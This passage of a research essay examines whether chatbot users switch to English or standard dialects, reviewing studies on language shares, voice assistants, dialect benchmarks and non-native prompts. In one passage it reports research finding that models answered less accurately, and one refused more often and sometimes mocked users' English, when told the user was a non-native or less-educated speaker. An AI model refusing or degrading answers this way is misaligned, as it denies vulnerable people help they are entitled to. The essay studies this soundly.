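Public collections of chats differ widely in how much English they contain. The 600 conversations that *Whose Facts Count?* examined included only one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Speakers of these three languages make up an estimated 14.3% of internet users, so a proportional sample would have included about 86 conversations in them. Yet in the Australian logs, where one might expect the most English, nearly 40% of conversations were in languages other than English. Besides Persian, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* lists Chinese (5.7%),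 Russian (4.8%), French (4.3%) and Yoruba (3.1%).

The Australian figures count conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can greatly affect them. The Yoruba share represents more than 1,100 conversations, which could come from a large group of Yoruba speakers, from a handful of enthusiasts or partly from errors in language detection. Still, the logs show that some people living in an English-speaking country use other languages with a chatbot.

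### Why most ChatGPT users can be writing in other languages

In the newest and largest source, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), English does not seem to dominate. People who mainly use another language made up more than half of ChatGPT's active users by June 2026. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

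These figures are compatible with a lot of switching to English. English speakers, as noted earlier, make up only about a quarter of internet users. If 45% of ChatGPT users wrote mainly in English, English would still have well over its proportional share, even though most users would be writing in other languages.

A change in who uses ChatGPT can also lower the share of English without anybody changing their habits. Suppose a chatbot has 50 users who grew up with English and 50 who grew up with Hindi. All the English speakers and 40 of the Hindi speakers write to it in English, so 90% of users write in English. Then 100 more people join who know little English and write in Hindi. The share falls to 45%, even though the same 40 Hindi speakers still write in English.

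Something like this may be happening in India. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) relayed Indian press reports in which Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January. Singh added that most of India does not use English as its main language, so OpenAI was concentrating on Hindi and regional languages. Future Indian users may be quite unlike the young daily users who took the Hindi version of the *REALITYTEST* survey.

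Users who don't write in English also aren't necessarily writing in their own language. A Guarani speaker in Paraguay who writes to ChatGPT in Spanish counts towards the non-English majority, as does a Kazakh speaker who writes in Russian. Since Spanish and Portuguese are the two leading languages after English, OpenAI's non-English total could include many speakers of Indigenous languages in Latin America.

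OpenAI's method also hides partial switching, because it classifies each user by the language of the largest share of their messages. A student who writes 60% of her messages in English and 40% in Papiamentu counts as an English user, while one who writes 60% in Spanish and 40% in English counts as a Spanish user. The method would count most of the Italians who use both Italian and English as users of only one.

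The rapid growth of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI ranked languages by the percentage increase in their share of users, which favours languages that started with almost none. In a hypothetical case, a language whose share rose tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2% of users, would rank above one whose share rose by half, from 10% to 15%, even though the second gained far more users.

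OpenAI also included only languages with at least a million active users. Papiamentu and Papiamento together have an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 speakers, so they could not appear on this list even if every speaker used them with ChatGPT. The ranking shows rapid growth in some languages that had few users in 2023, but it leaves out most of the world's small languages.

OpenAI's data also leave out some of the uses for which English is probably most common. They exclude users under 18 and cover only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. As Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* points out, they omit OpenAI's products for businesses and education and its coding tool, Codex. If people in other countries also prefer English for work, as the Italians did, including these products would raise the share of English.

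OpenAI's figures show that at least a million people now write to ChatGPT mostly in Burmese, a language with little digital text. Even allowing for how OpenAI counts, this is strong evidence that many speakers of such a language will use it with a chatbot rather than switch. Some of them may have begun in English and returned to Burmese as the models improved, while others may be new to ChatGPT. To distinguish these groups, OpenAI would need to publish data on how individual users' languages change over time. To measure switching, it would also need to know which languages those users speak with other people.

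### People who do not use chatbots

People whose language a chatbot handles badly can switch to English or not use the chatbot. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the second response in Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people use AI in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, an average of 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

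Much of this difference has causes other than language, since countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer. Misra and colleagues therefore adjusted for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. Their model predicted that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if language were not an obstacle, but only about 10% did. The remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points is less than a fifth of the original one. It equals 17% of the predicted rate and 21% of the actual rate. Misra and colleagues' headline figure of about 20% is based on the actual rate.

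The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38% of the actual rate. Misra and colleagues tried four statistical methods, which put the gap between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the four intervals just included zero. Because the methods all used the same data, their agreement is weaker support than four separate studies would give. Suitable comparison countries were also scarce. After the other countries were weighted to resemble those with low-resource languages, the comparison had only as much information as about 21 countries would provide.

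The gap may also have causes that the model leaves out. The countries with low-resource languages include Afghanistan, Burma and the Central African Republic, where war could reduce AI use in ways that income and internet access don't capture. The model also doesn't adjust for literacy or schooling. Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent barrier, but their data show only that a gap remains after the adjustments they made.

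The way Misra and colleagues classify countries could hide part of the effect. They count Angola, Benin, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as countries with high-resource languages, although many people there mainly speak languages with little digital text. If language keeps some of those people from using AI, the comparison group's rate of AI use is lower and the gap looks smaller. When they classified countries by other rules, they found gaps of a similar size or larger.

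Chat logs can make switching to English look more common than it is, because they leave out people who don't use chatbots. For example, half the people in a town might be comfortable writing English and half not. If the second half give up on the chatbot because it can't handle their language, nearly all the town's remaining chats may be in English. An analyst who compared those chats with the languages of the town might mistake the large excess of English for widespread switching, when much of it would result from people leaving.

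## Do dialect speakers move to the standard with machines?

People can also switch from one variety of English to another. If a speaker of African American English writes to a chatbot in standard English, the language counts above won't show the switch, because they count both varieties as English.

The best evidence that dialect speakers adapt to machines comes from voice assistants and dictation software, but much of it is about how people sound. Someone who slowly and clearly tells a voice assistant "My landlord be coming in without knocking" has adapted to the machine but kept her dialect. If she had said "My landlord keeps coming in without knocking," she would have switched to standard English.

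### Being misheard

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, followed 30 African American users of voice technology for two weeks. The participants, all native speakers of English, recorded short videos and answered questions about what they had asked a device to do and how it had gone. When the technology made errors, 23 felt frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. When asked, 28 of the 30 (93%) said they changed the way they talk to get different results. Twenty said having to do this bothered them, and five said it made them self-conscious.

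Mengesha and colleagues screened 1,865 people and selected only those who had experienced errors and believed that their way of speaking caused them. People who believe this have an obvious reason to speak differently, so the 93% is not an estimate for African American users in general. Even in this group, opinions about the cause varied. Of the 28 people who answered a question about race, 15 agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while 8 strongly disagreed.

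It is also unclear what participants changed. They were asked about any change in "the way you talk", although Mengesha and colleagues describe the answers as changes of dialect. One participant reported changing vocabulary, saying that speaking clearly and leaving out everyday slang usually works. Another mentioned only getting a clear and concise response. Mengesha and colleagues cite an earlier finding that speakers lengthen their vowels after a recognition error, which is not a feature of any regional dialect. They call for research on whether African American speakers change their dialect features. The study is therefore good evidence that these users adapted their speech but weak evidence that they moved to standard grammar.

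Speech recognition errors may give people more reason to change their pronunciation than their grammar. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 test of systems from five large companies found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems' trouble with the sounds and rhythm of African American English. If they are right, a speaker who replaced "he be late" with "he's usually late" but kept the same pronunciation might not be transcribed much more accurately.

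### A voice for machines

Speakers also change how they sound when they only imagine talking to a device. Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, asked people to imagine talking to a voice assistant, a close friend or relative, and a stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology asked all three imagined listeners the same questions, producing 153 recordings. They spoke more slowly to the assistant than to either person, and their pitch varied less.

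These are changes in delivery. The participants repeated the same questions, so they had little room to change their grammar or vocabulary, and the experiment can't show whether they would have done so in a free conversation.

Many speakers of standard English also slow down for voice assistants, as some speakers of African American English do, though they have no particular reason to hide a dialect. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, both adults and school-age children took longer over their utterances and spoke at a higher pitch when addressing a smart speaker than when addressing a person in the room. Other experiments have found slower speech to robots and computer avatars.

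Cohn and Mengesha found that participants' adjustments did not depend on how often they reported recognition errors. If people slowed down only because a device kept mishearing them, those with the most errors should have slowed down most. Cohn suggests that people have a set "mode" for talking to technology, which resembles the idea that a situation has its own expected language. But 19 people is a small sample for detecting a link between errors and adjustments, and all of them had experienced problems. Comparing them with people who had never had any would be a stronger test.

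### Changing words as well as tone

Interviews provide better evidence that some people change their vocabulary. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studied 30 Black adults aged 50 or over in lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit. The participants kept a diary of health questions for five days, discussed them with the researchers and then put questions to a Google Home smart speaker.

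Many participants said they had to give up informal contractions. Dropping "gonna" and "wanna", which are casual forms in many varieties of English, is a change of register, while replacing "fixin" (getting ready to do something), which is closer to African American English, is a change of dialect. One participant said that a user had to change both words and diction, with "no ebonic" (Ebonics is an older name for African American English). Another compared the change to the code-switching that Black Americans do "all the time" with different people.

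Harrington and colleagues use "code-switching" broadly, to mean adjusting one's speech, appearance and expression to fit a setting. These participants mostly describe switching, because they aimed for standard English throughout a request.

When a request failed, though, the participants repeated themselves, raised their voices, pronounced words with exaggerated care or rephrased the question. One woman asked how to find out whether she was diabetic and got no useful answer, then asked what to do if she was diabetic and heard about early signs and symptoms. She changed the content of her question more than its dialect. Harrington and colleagues did not count dialect features in the requests, so their evidence of switching comes from what people said about themselves.

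Some of the trouble had little to do with dialect. Seventeen of the 30 had never used a stand-alone voice assistant before, and all but two struggled to wake the device with the right phrase. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age does, but they had no comparison group of white or younger users, so they can't say how much each contributed.

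Participants sometimes abandoned a question and asked about something else. The device's records could then mislead an analyst, because they would contain less dialect than the questions people had wanted to ask. The same can happen when people give up on a chatbot altogether.

Adapting also takes effort. One participant said that she would have to write her questions down first, which defeats the purpose of a device meant for quick spoken requests. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) studied this effort among speakers of African American English. According to Sandoval and colleagues' summary of the findings, people often have to adapt their speech proactively, which leads to frustration and alienation. This is evidence that people adapt, but adapting could mean either speaking more clearly or changing one's grammar.

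Some of Harrington's participants likewise assumed in advance that they would need to speak closer to standard English. Together with Cohn and Mengesha's result, this suggests that people may keep adapting for a while after speech recognition improves, because they adapt without waiting for an error.

People may switch to standard English for reasons other than being understood. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who spoke English as a second language used standard English with voice assistants to practise it or to present themselves as upwardly mobile. Both reasons would remain even if the assistants recognised speech better.

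### What changes when people type

Typed messages have no accent, pitch or speed, so people can adapt only their words, grammar, spelling and punctuation. That makes typed chats, in principle, a better place to look for switching. But users of voice technology said they adapted mainly to avoid being misheard, and a chatbot can't mishear typed words. The 93% figure from Mengesha and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence of how many people switch when they type.

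Typed chats also need a different human comparison, because many people write in a more standard English than they speak, no matter who is reading. A fair comparison would match a person's messages to a chatbot with their texts to a friend. This is possible for African American English, which is mainly spoken but, as Sandoval and colleagues note, increasingly common in texting and on social media.

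The chat logs contain little obvious dialect. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, ran software that recognises dialect features on 162,842 English opening messages from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs. After a panel checked a sample of the results, the researchers estimated that about 0.12% of the messages (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.25%), or roughly 195, contained one of the features of African American English that they looked for.

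How low this rate is depends on what share of the messages came from speakers of the dialect, which the logs do not record. If they wrote 1% of the messages, about 12% of their messages contained a feature, and if they wrote 5%, about 2.4% did. To tell whether they switched, we would also need to know how often the same people use these features when they text friends, because someone who uses them in a tenth of their texts to friends and a tenth of their messages to ChatGPT hasn't switched.

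Kou and colleagues examined only opening messages. Later messages might contain less dialect, because chatbots rarely reply in African American English. On 2 October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent five chatbots 100 requests, each written in several varieties. For African American English, the difference in dialect features between replies to the dialect and standard versions was less than 1% of the difference between the requests themselves. For Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language of Nigeria, it was between 12% and 50%, depending on the chatbot. A Pidgin speaker may therefore see some Pidgin in the replies, while a speaker of African American English will see almost only standard English.

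People pick up some of a chatbot's wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely people were to use a type of common word, such as a pronoun or article, just after their partner had used one. The average increase was 3.5 percentage points for people writing to ChatGPT in English, and between 2.0 and 3.6 points in two collections of written dialogue between people. Users also picked up ChatGPT's nouns about as much as people picked up each other's.

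This makes a gradual drift towards standard English plausible, but Blevins did not measure dialect. African American English and standard English share nearly all of their pronouns and articles, so matching a chatbot's use of those words would reveal little about a change of dialect. The rate at which users matched the chatbot also did not consistently rise or fall over a conversation. People who had already switched to standard English before they started typing would show no drift.

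Speakers of African American English in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) preferred a chatbot that used standard English, but they may not use standard English themselves when they write to one.

### The German comparison

Dialect speakers in the German-speaking countries usually also speak Standard German. A switch to Standard German, like a switch to standard English, raises the question of whether people write differently to machines than to each other.

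*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Although 53% said their dialect was only spoken and not well suited to writing, 66% wrote it at least occasionally. The most common uses were text messages (57%), then letters and emails (26%).

Many respondents wanted to use dialect with machines, especially aloud. Virtual assistants that understand dialect appealed to 71% of respondents, and chatbots that understand it appealed to 52%. Search engines that accept dialect had 43% in favour and 43% against. Some respondents said they found Standard German easier to write, while others wanted to search for dialect words that have no direct equivalent in the standard.

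These answers suggest that some people may write in the standard because it is easier, even when they value their dialect. A person who finds Standard German easier to type might use it even with a chatbot that handles dialect well. She would be adapting to the machine if she texted her friends in dialect despite the extra effort, but not if she texted them in Standard German too.

Whether Swiss users switch to the standard with chatbots can depend on whether their messages are compared with their speech or their writing. Dialect has high prestige in Switzerland, and 87% of the 46 Swiss respondents favoured assistants that understand it, yet people often reserve Standard German for writing. A Swiss user who types Standard German to a chatbot may be writing as she would to a colleague, even though she would speak to that colleague in dialect.

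The survey measured wishes rather than behaviour. Blaschke and colleagues asked whether each technology would be useful, not whether people would use it, partly because they doubted that people could predict their own use accurately. They recruited partly through dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Still, 31% said they would use their dialect more often if suitable technology existed, so a lack of tools may be part of the reason some speakers use the standard.

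### Why chat logs miss dialect switching

A language detector usually has one label for English, so it labels "She working today" and "She is working today" the same way. Counting languages therefore cannot reveal a move from dialect to standard English. Researchers have to look for individual features of the dialect, which is difficult.

Software that detects dialect features can do well in a test but badly on real chats because the features are rare in real chats. If 100 out of 100,000 messages contain a feature, a program that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 0.4% of the others will produce about 400 false alarms, and only one in five flagged messages will contain the feature.

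Kou and colleagues ran into this problem. Most of their recognisers made very few mistakes on test sets where half the sentences contained the feature being detected. In WildChat, however, the panel confirmed only 3 of 13 flagged cases of African American English and none of 5 flagged cases of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Story-writing templates, computer code and people's names caused many of the false alarms.

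The 0.12% estimate corrects for false alarms but hardly at all for dialect that the software missed, because the panel checked only two messages that the software hadn't flagged. Kou and colleagues also left out some of the best-known features of African American English because their software couldn't recognise them reliably. These include omitting "is" or "are", as in "she working", and omitting the -s, as in "he eat". A writer who used only those features would not be counted.

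Their selection of messages probably removed more dialect. They kept only messages of 20 to 300 words, which would exclude an 11-word message such as "My landlord be coming in without knocking. Can he do that?" People may be most likely to write as they talk when they ask short, casual questions.

Casual typing creates the opposite error. Somebody who types "you open today?" may be leaving out "are" because her dialect allows it or because she is in a hurry. In the messages Zhang and Yu studied, people wrote less formally to chatbots than to human agents, but no less informatively or clearly, which suggests that they were putting less effort into form without saying less.

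A regular dialect form may count as a mistake in an overall grammar score like theirs, which measures how fluent and correct a message is. The score therefore cannot distinguish a person who keeps her dialect from one who types carelessly.

### An experiment on the same people

The experiment suggested earlier for languages, which compares how the same people write to a person and to a chatbot, would also work for dialects. It could use Cohn and Mengesha's three listeners, with each participant writing to a friend, a helpful stranger and a chatbot, in random order, about similar everyday problems. Comparing the friend with the stranger would show the effect of familiarity, and comparing the stranger with the chatbot would show the effect of writing to a machine.

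Every conversation should begin with an empty text box, so that no greeting suggests a variety. Several short tasks would be better than one long conversation, because the partner's replies can influence every message after the first. The tasks should also give people reasons to use the dialect features being studied. For example, describing what a neighbour does every weekend invites the habitual "be" and verbs that take an -s in standard English.

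Human coders who know the dialect would then mark its features without knowing who had received each message. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) provides a suitable checklist for African American English, including the habitual "be", "ain't", an omitted "is", a missing -s and "done" for a completed action. Kou and colleagues' measure divides the number of dialect features in a text by the number of places where such a feature could have occurred. This is fairer than a simple count, which would give higher scores to people who write long messages.

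In the invented message "He ain't called, she working today, and my sister knows it," the writer uses "ain't" and leaves out "is", but keeps the -s in "knows". She uses a dialect feature in two of three possible places, which gives a score of 67%. With only three places, one different choice would move the score by 33 points, so each participant would need to write enough messages to provide dozens of such places.

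The table shows how to read some possible results, using invented scores.

| To a friend | To a stranger | To a chatbot | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% | The writer moves to the standard with anyone unfamiliar, and the machine adds nothing |
| 40% | 35% | 10% | The writer moves to the standard mainly with the machine |
| 40% | 10% | 35% | The writer treats the chatbot more like a friend than a stranger |
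| 10% | 10% | 10% | The writer uses little dialect in writing to anybody |

To separate dialect from hasty typing, the researchers should give the same tasks to people who speak only standard English. If this group also leaves out "is" more often with the chatbot, the increase reflects terse writing, and the researchers can allow for it in the dialect speakers' scores.

Participants who know that linguists will read their messages may still write more carefully than usual. Volunteers could donate old text messages and chatbot histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers did with their ChatGPT conversations. These would show how people wrote before they knew about the study. However, people would have discussed different topics with friends than with chatbots, and the friends would have to agree to share their messages.

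## Does standard English get better answers, and is that why people switch?

Whether the student from Curaçao gets better answers in English depends on the language she would otherwise use, how well she writes English and what she is asking for. Better answers may not be why she switches, though. People can keep believing that English gets better answers after the gap has closed, or prefer English for reasons unrelated to quality.

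### The gap between languages

In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of the models' output varies by language. The company tested them on GMMLU, a general-knowledge test in many languages, and on MILU, which covers Indian languages.

Scores from older models show which languages have lagged and how fast that can change. For GPT-4o's 2024 system card, OpenAI tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, translated into five African languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

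| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-4 did little better than that in Hausa, Amharic, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, whereas GPT-4o got at least 65% right in every language. The gap between English and Hausa shrank from 61 points with GPT-4 to 19 with GPT-4o, and the gap between English and Yoruba shrank from 58 to 29. These scores are too old to describe today's models, but they show that a user's past experience of a chatbot in her own language can quickly go out of date.

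For several widely spoken languages, the gap on multiple-choice tests had nearly closed by late 2025, even in a small model. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists October 2025 scores for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. It scored 77.4 in English and Japanese, 77.8 in German and 77.3 in Spanish. Its scores were slightly lower in Bengali (75.6), Thai (74.6), Arabic (74.1) and Korean (73.9). Arabic was among the languages below the threshold of 65 in the study of Copilot users. Its score here is much higher, although the two scores come from different models and versions of the test.

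The page also lists results for the same model with a translation step for every question. Scores rose to 77.8 for Arabic and 76.3 for Korean but fell to 76.0 for Japanese. The English score rose by 0.8 points even though English questions need no translation, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

African languages had much more room for improvement, judging by their low scores in the Copilot study. The likely cause is the shortage of text described earlier. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. He argues that models are less accurate in languages with little text online, but he doesn't measure their accuracy.

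Knowledge tests can also make the gap look smaller than it is for writing. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025) surveyed 301 freelance writers around the start of 2025 and asked them to rate how well chatbots performed in other languages, with English fixed at 10. French averaged 8.5, Spanish 8.3, German 8.0, Arabic 7.6 and Swahili 7.3, each rated by 8 to 25 people. Yoruba got a 4, Bemba a 3 and Nigerian Pidgin a 2, but only one person rated each.

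Some of these writers also used a chatbot to write a non-English advertisement for a local event. A German writer had to correct the level of formality, and a Ukrainian writer replaced a phrase that made no sense. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal either problem. But 6 of the 36 writers needed almost no edits, including some who wrote in Greek and Swedish.

### Questions in African American English

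The best evidence on dialect comes from tests that its speakers helped to write. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who did not speak the dialect then checked, with help from GPT-4o, that the rewrites kept essential details such as numbers and conditions, so the two versions of each question have the same correct answer.

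The average score across the models tested in late 2024 fell from 59.7% on the standard English questions to 52.9% on the dialect versions. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to only 86.6%. Most leading models now reason in a similar way, so their gap may also be small, but these results can't confirm it.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy came from the planning questions, which ask how long a set of steps will take when some of them can overlap. GPT-4o answered 78.3% of these correctly in standard English and 31.2% in dialect. When Lin and colleagues told it to reason step by step, the scores were 76.2% and 66.2%, so the gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 10.

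Rewording the questions may explain part of the drop, whatever the dialect. The original questions are public, so models may have seen them in training and found any new version harder. Some rewrites may also be less precise, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer".

Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by adding typos to the standard questions until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the dialect was. The larger models still did worse on the dialect, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the gap. A stricter test would have the same writers reword each question in both varieties and compare how well models answer the two new versions, which would better measure the effect of dialect.

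A dialect speaker could ask the model to rephrase her question in standard English before answering it, instead of switching herself. Lin and colleagues tested this too and found that it generally improved the answers, but the dialect questions still scored below standard English questions asked without the extra step. The models also produced more tokens, so a dialect speaker who pays by the token could spend more than a standard English speaker and still get worse answers.

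### Why machine-written dialect can mislead

Hiring dialect speakers is slow and expensive, so many researchers generate dialect with software. One method applies grammatical rules, turning "He doesn't take any breaks" into "He don't take no breaks", for example. When Lin and colleagues used such rules, scores generally fell as they added more dialect features, but never as far as with the human rewrites. Rule-based tests may therefore understate the gap, because real speakers also phrase things and give instructions differently.

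A language model can rewrite a whole passage more freely. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from 12 tests into African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English. They gave it three example sentences for each variety, taken from a database of English dialects. They discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, and native speakers rated a sample of 120. Average ratings for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7.

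Gupta and colleagues conclude that models do consistently worse on dialect, but their results vary greatly between tests. The table shows the range of scores for DeepSeek-v3, one of the five models they tested, when not told to reason step by step.

| Test | Standard English | Five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 91.3–91.6% | 89.7–90.8% |
| Simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 94.1–94.2% | 92.5–93.0% |
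| Longer arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 89.3–89.5% | 51.3–60.9% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 81.5–81.7% | 54.2–62.6% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 89.8–90.0% | 89.6–91.9% |

The pronoun results look suspicious. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, and DeepSeek-v3 did only slightly better in four of the five dialects. The dialects differ considerably, so it would be odd if all of them made pronouns almost impossible to follow. GPT-4o may instead have spoiled some questions by changing the pronoun or the sentence around it. A sample of 120 rewrites, spread across 12 tests and five dialects, would contain only about two for each test in each dialect, too few to rule this out.

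Other results favour dialect by implausibly large margins. On one programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.9% in Chicano English and 74.2% in standard English. GPT-4o may have made the instructions clearer when it rewrote them, or the discarded questions may have been harder than the rest.

EnDive also differs from ordinary use because it discards rewrites that are close to the original. A real message in dialect may contain only one or two dialect features, and the chat logs described earlier suggest that most messages contain none. EnDive therefore measures how well models handle heavy, machine-written dialect. The human rewrites are a better guide to what a speaker would lose by staying in her dialect.

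### What imperfect English costs

Someone who learned English as a second language may get worse answers from a chatbot than a fluent writer would. The most detailed estimate of this difference comes from *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). To test the effect of fluency, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens created FABLE, a set of 190,911 English requests. They started with real requests to chatbots for writing tasks, such as drafting an email, summarising a text or writing a story.

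They took requests in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of proficiency. The levels follow a rubric for marking English learners' essays, which scores each of five dimensions from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas |
| Organisation | Logical order and coherence |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
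| Language use | Grammar and sentence construction |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and layout |

One translation might have good vocabulary but poor spelling, and another the reverse. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale, using a careful translation of the original request to judge each answer by what the user had wanted.

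Requests that scored one point higher on a dimension of fluency got answers that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better, while a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This matters most to people who use a chatbot to make up for their limited English.

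Writing in English is not the only reason for the worse answers. A request scores low on content when its ideas are undeveloped, and such a vague request would probably get a worse answer in any language. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some answers may have been worse because the translation lost part of the request. In a further analysis of pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The overall pattern is more convincing than the figure for any single dimension.

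*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts from native English speakers in Western countries, native speakers elsewhere and non-native speakers, using more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people. Models' performance varied with the group that wrote the prompt on classification tasks, in which a model chooses a category, but the differences were small when models generated text.

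The two findings can be reconciled. Zhou and colleagues found an effect of only 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and they had about 170,000 answers (34 models times 5,000 requests) to detect it with. A smaller study could easily miss an effect of this size.

The studies also covered different ranges of English. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included very poor English, while Reusens and colleagues' participants probably wrote it reasonably well, since they could take part in a study of English prompts. Zhou and colleagues' machine-written requests also varied in content and organisation, which can be good or bad at any level of fluency. For a user with decent English, Reusens and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, because real people wrote the prompts. FABLE is more informative about people who struggle to explain what they want.

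Information about a user may also affect a model's answers. Reusens and colleagues found that telling a model whether the writer was a native speaker strongly affected its answers on objective classification tasks, even when the information was false. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short biographies of imaginary users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered fewer questions correctly when the biography described a non-native speaker or someone with little education.

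Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when an invented biography described the user as foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some refusals were condescending or mocked the user's English. These models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies may have exaggerated the effect. They also didn't test questions written by such people. The study shows that what a model is told about a user can affect its answers, but not how much worse the answers would be if a learner wrote in her own English.

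### When does switching pay?

Switching improves the answer only if the gain from using English is larger than the loss from writing it less fluently:

net benefit = gain from fluent English − loss from less fluent English

FABLE gives a rough estimate of the loss. A user who scores two points below a fluent writer on one dimension loses 0.08 to 0.28 points (2 × 0.04 to 2 × 0.14). If she scores two points lower on two dimensions and the effects add up, she loses 0.16 to 0.56 points.

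Zhou and colleagues did not compare the answers with answers to the original Chinese requests, so FABLE does not measure the gain. The table uses three invented gains to show how the balance can change.

| Gain from fluent English | Net benefit if the loss is 0.08 | Net benefit if the loss is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| 0.20 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.60 | +0.52 | +0.32 |

If a model handles a user's own language almost as well as English, even a small loss of fluency can cancel the gain from switching. This may often be the case for speakers of German or Spanish. English can be the better choice, even for someone who writes it poorly, when the model handles their own language badly, as GPT-4 did with Yoruba. The test scores above can't be used to fill in the missing figure for the gain, because there is no fixed way to convert a percentage of correct answers into points on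 a quality scale.

The calculation also assumes that people write their own language fluently. Some don't, because their schools taught them to write in another one. The student from Curaçao may speak Papiamentu better than English but have more practice at writing English. She would then lose almost nothing by switching, and might even gain. The same applies to a dialect speaker who has always written in the standard language.

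An answer is also of little use if the reader can't follow it. A user with limited English might get a more accurate explanation of a medical letter in English but understand less of it. The ratings in FABLE reflect the quality of the answer itself, so they don't account for how well the user understands it.

The gain from switching probably varies with the subject too. In the Italian survey reported in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, 334 people described errors or stereotypes they had seen in chatbot answers. The largest group of comments (100) described invented facts, often about Italian history or culture, and a few people had received references to laws that don't exist. Asking in English may not help if a model lacks knowledge of Italian law.

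Researchers could measure the whole trade-off by asking bilingual people to write the same request in both languages, as they normally would. Judges who read both languages would rate the answers without knowing which request produced each one, and the writers would say which answer they found more useful. The comparison would reflect both the benefit of using English and the difficulty of writing and reading it.

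### The reasons people give

About half of the chatbot users in the Italian survey use English as well as Italian, even though chatbots handle Italian well. This suggests that quality is not the only reason people switch. In the survey, 529 people added comments about their choice, and the researchers used software to group the comments by topic.

| Main topic of the comment | People |
|---|---|
| It depends on the context, often English for work and Italian for personal matters | 207 |
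| Italian is their native language and is easier | 95 |
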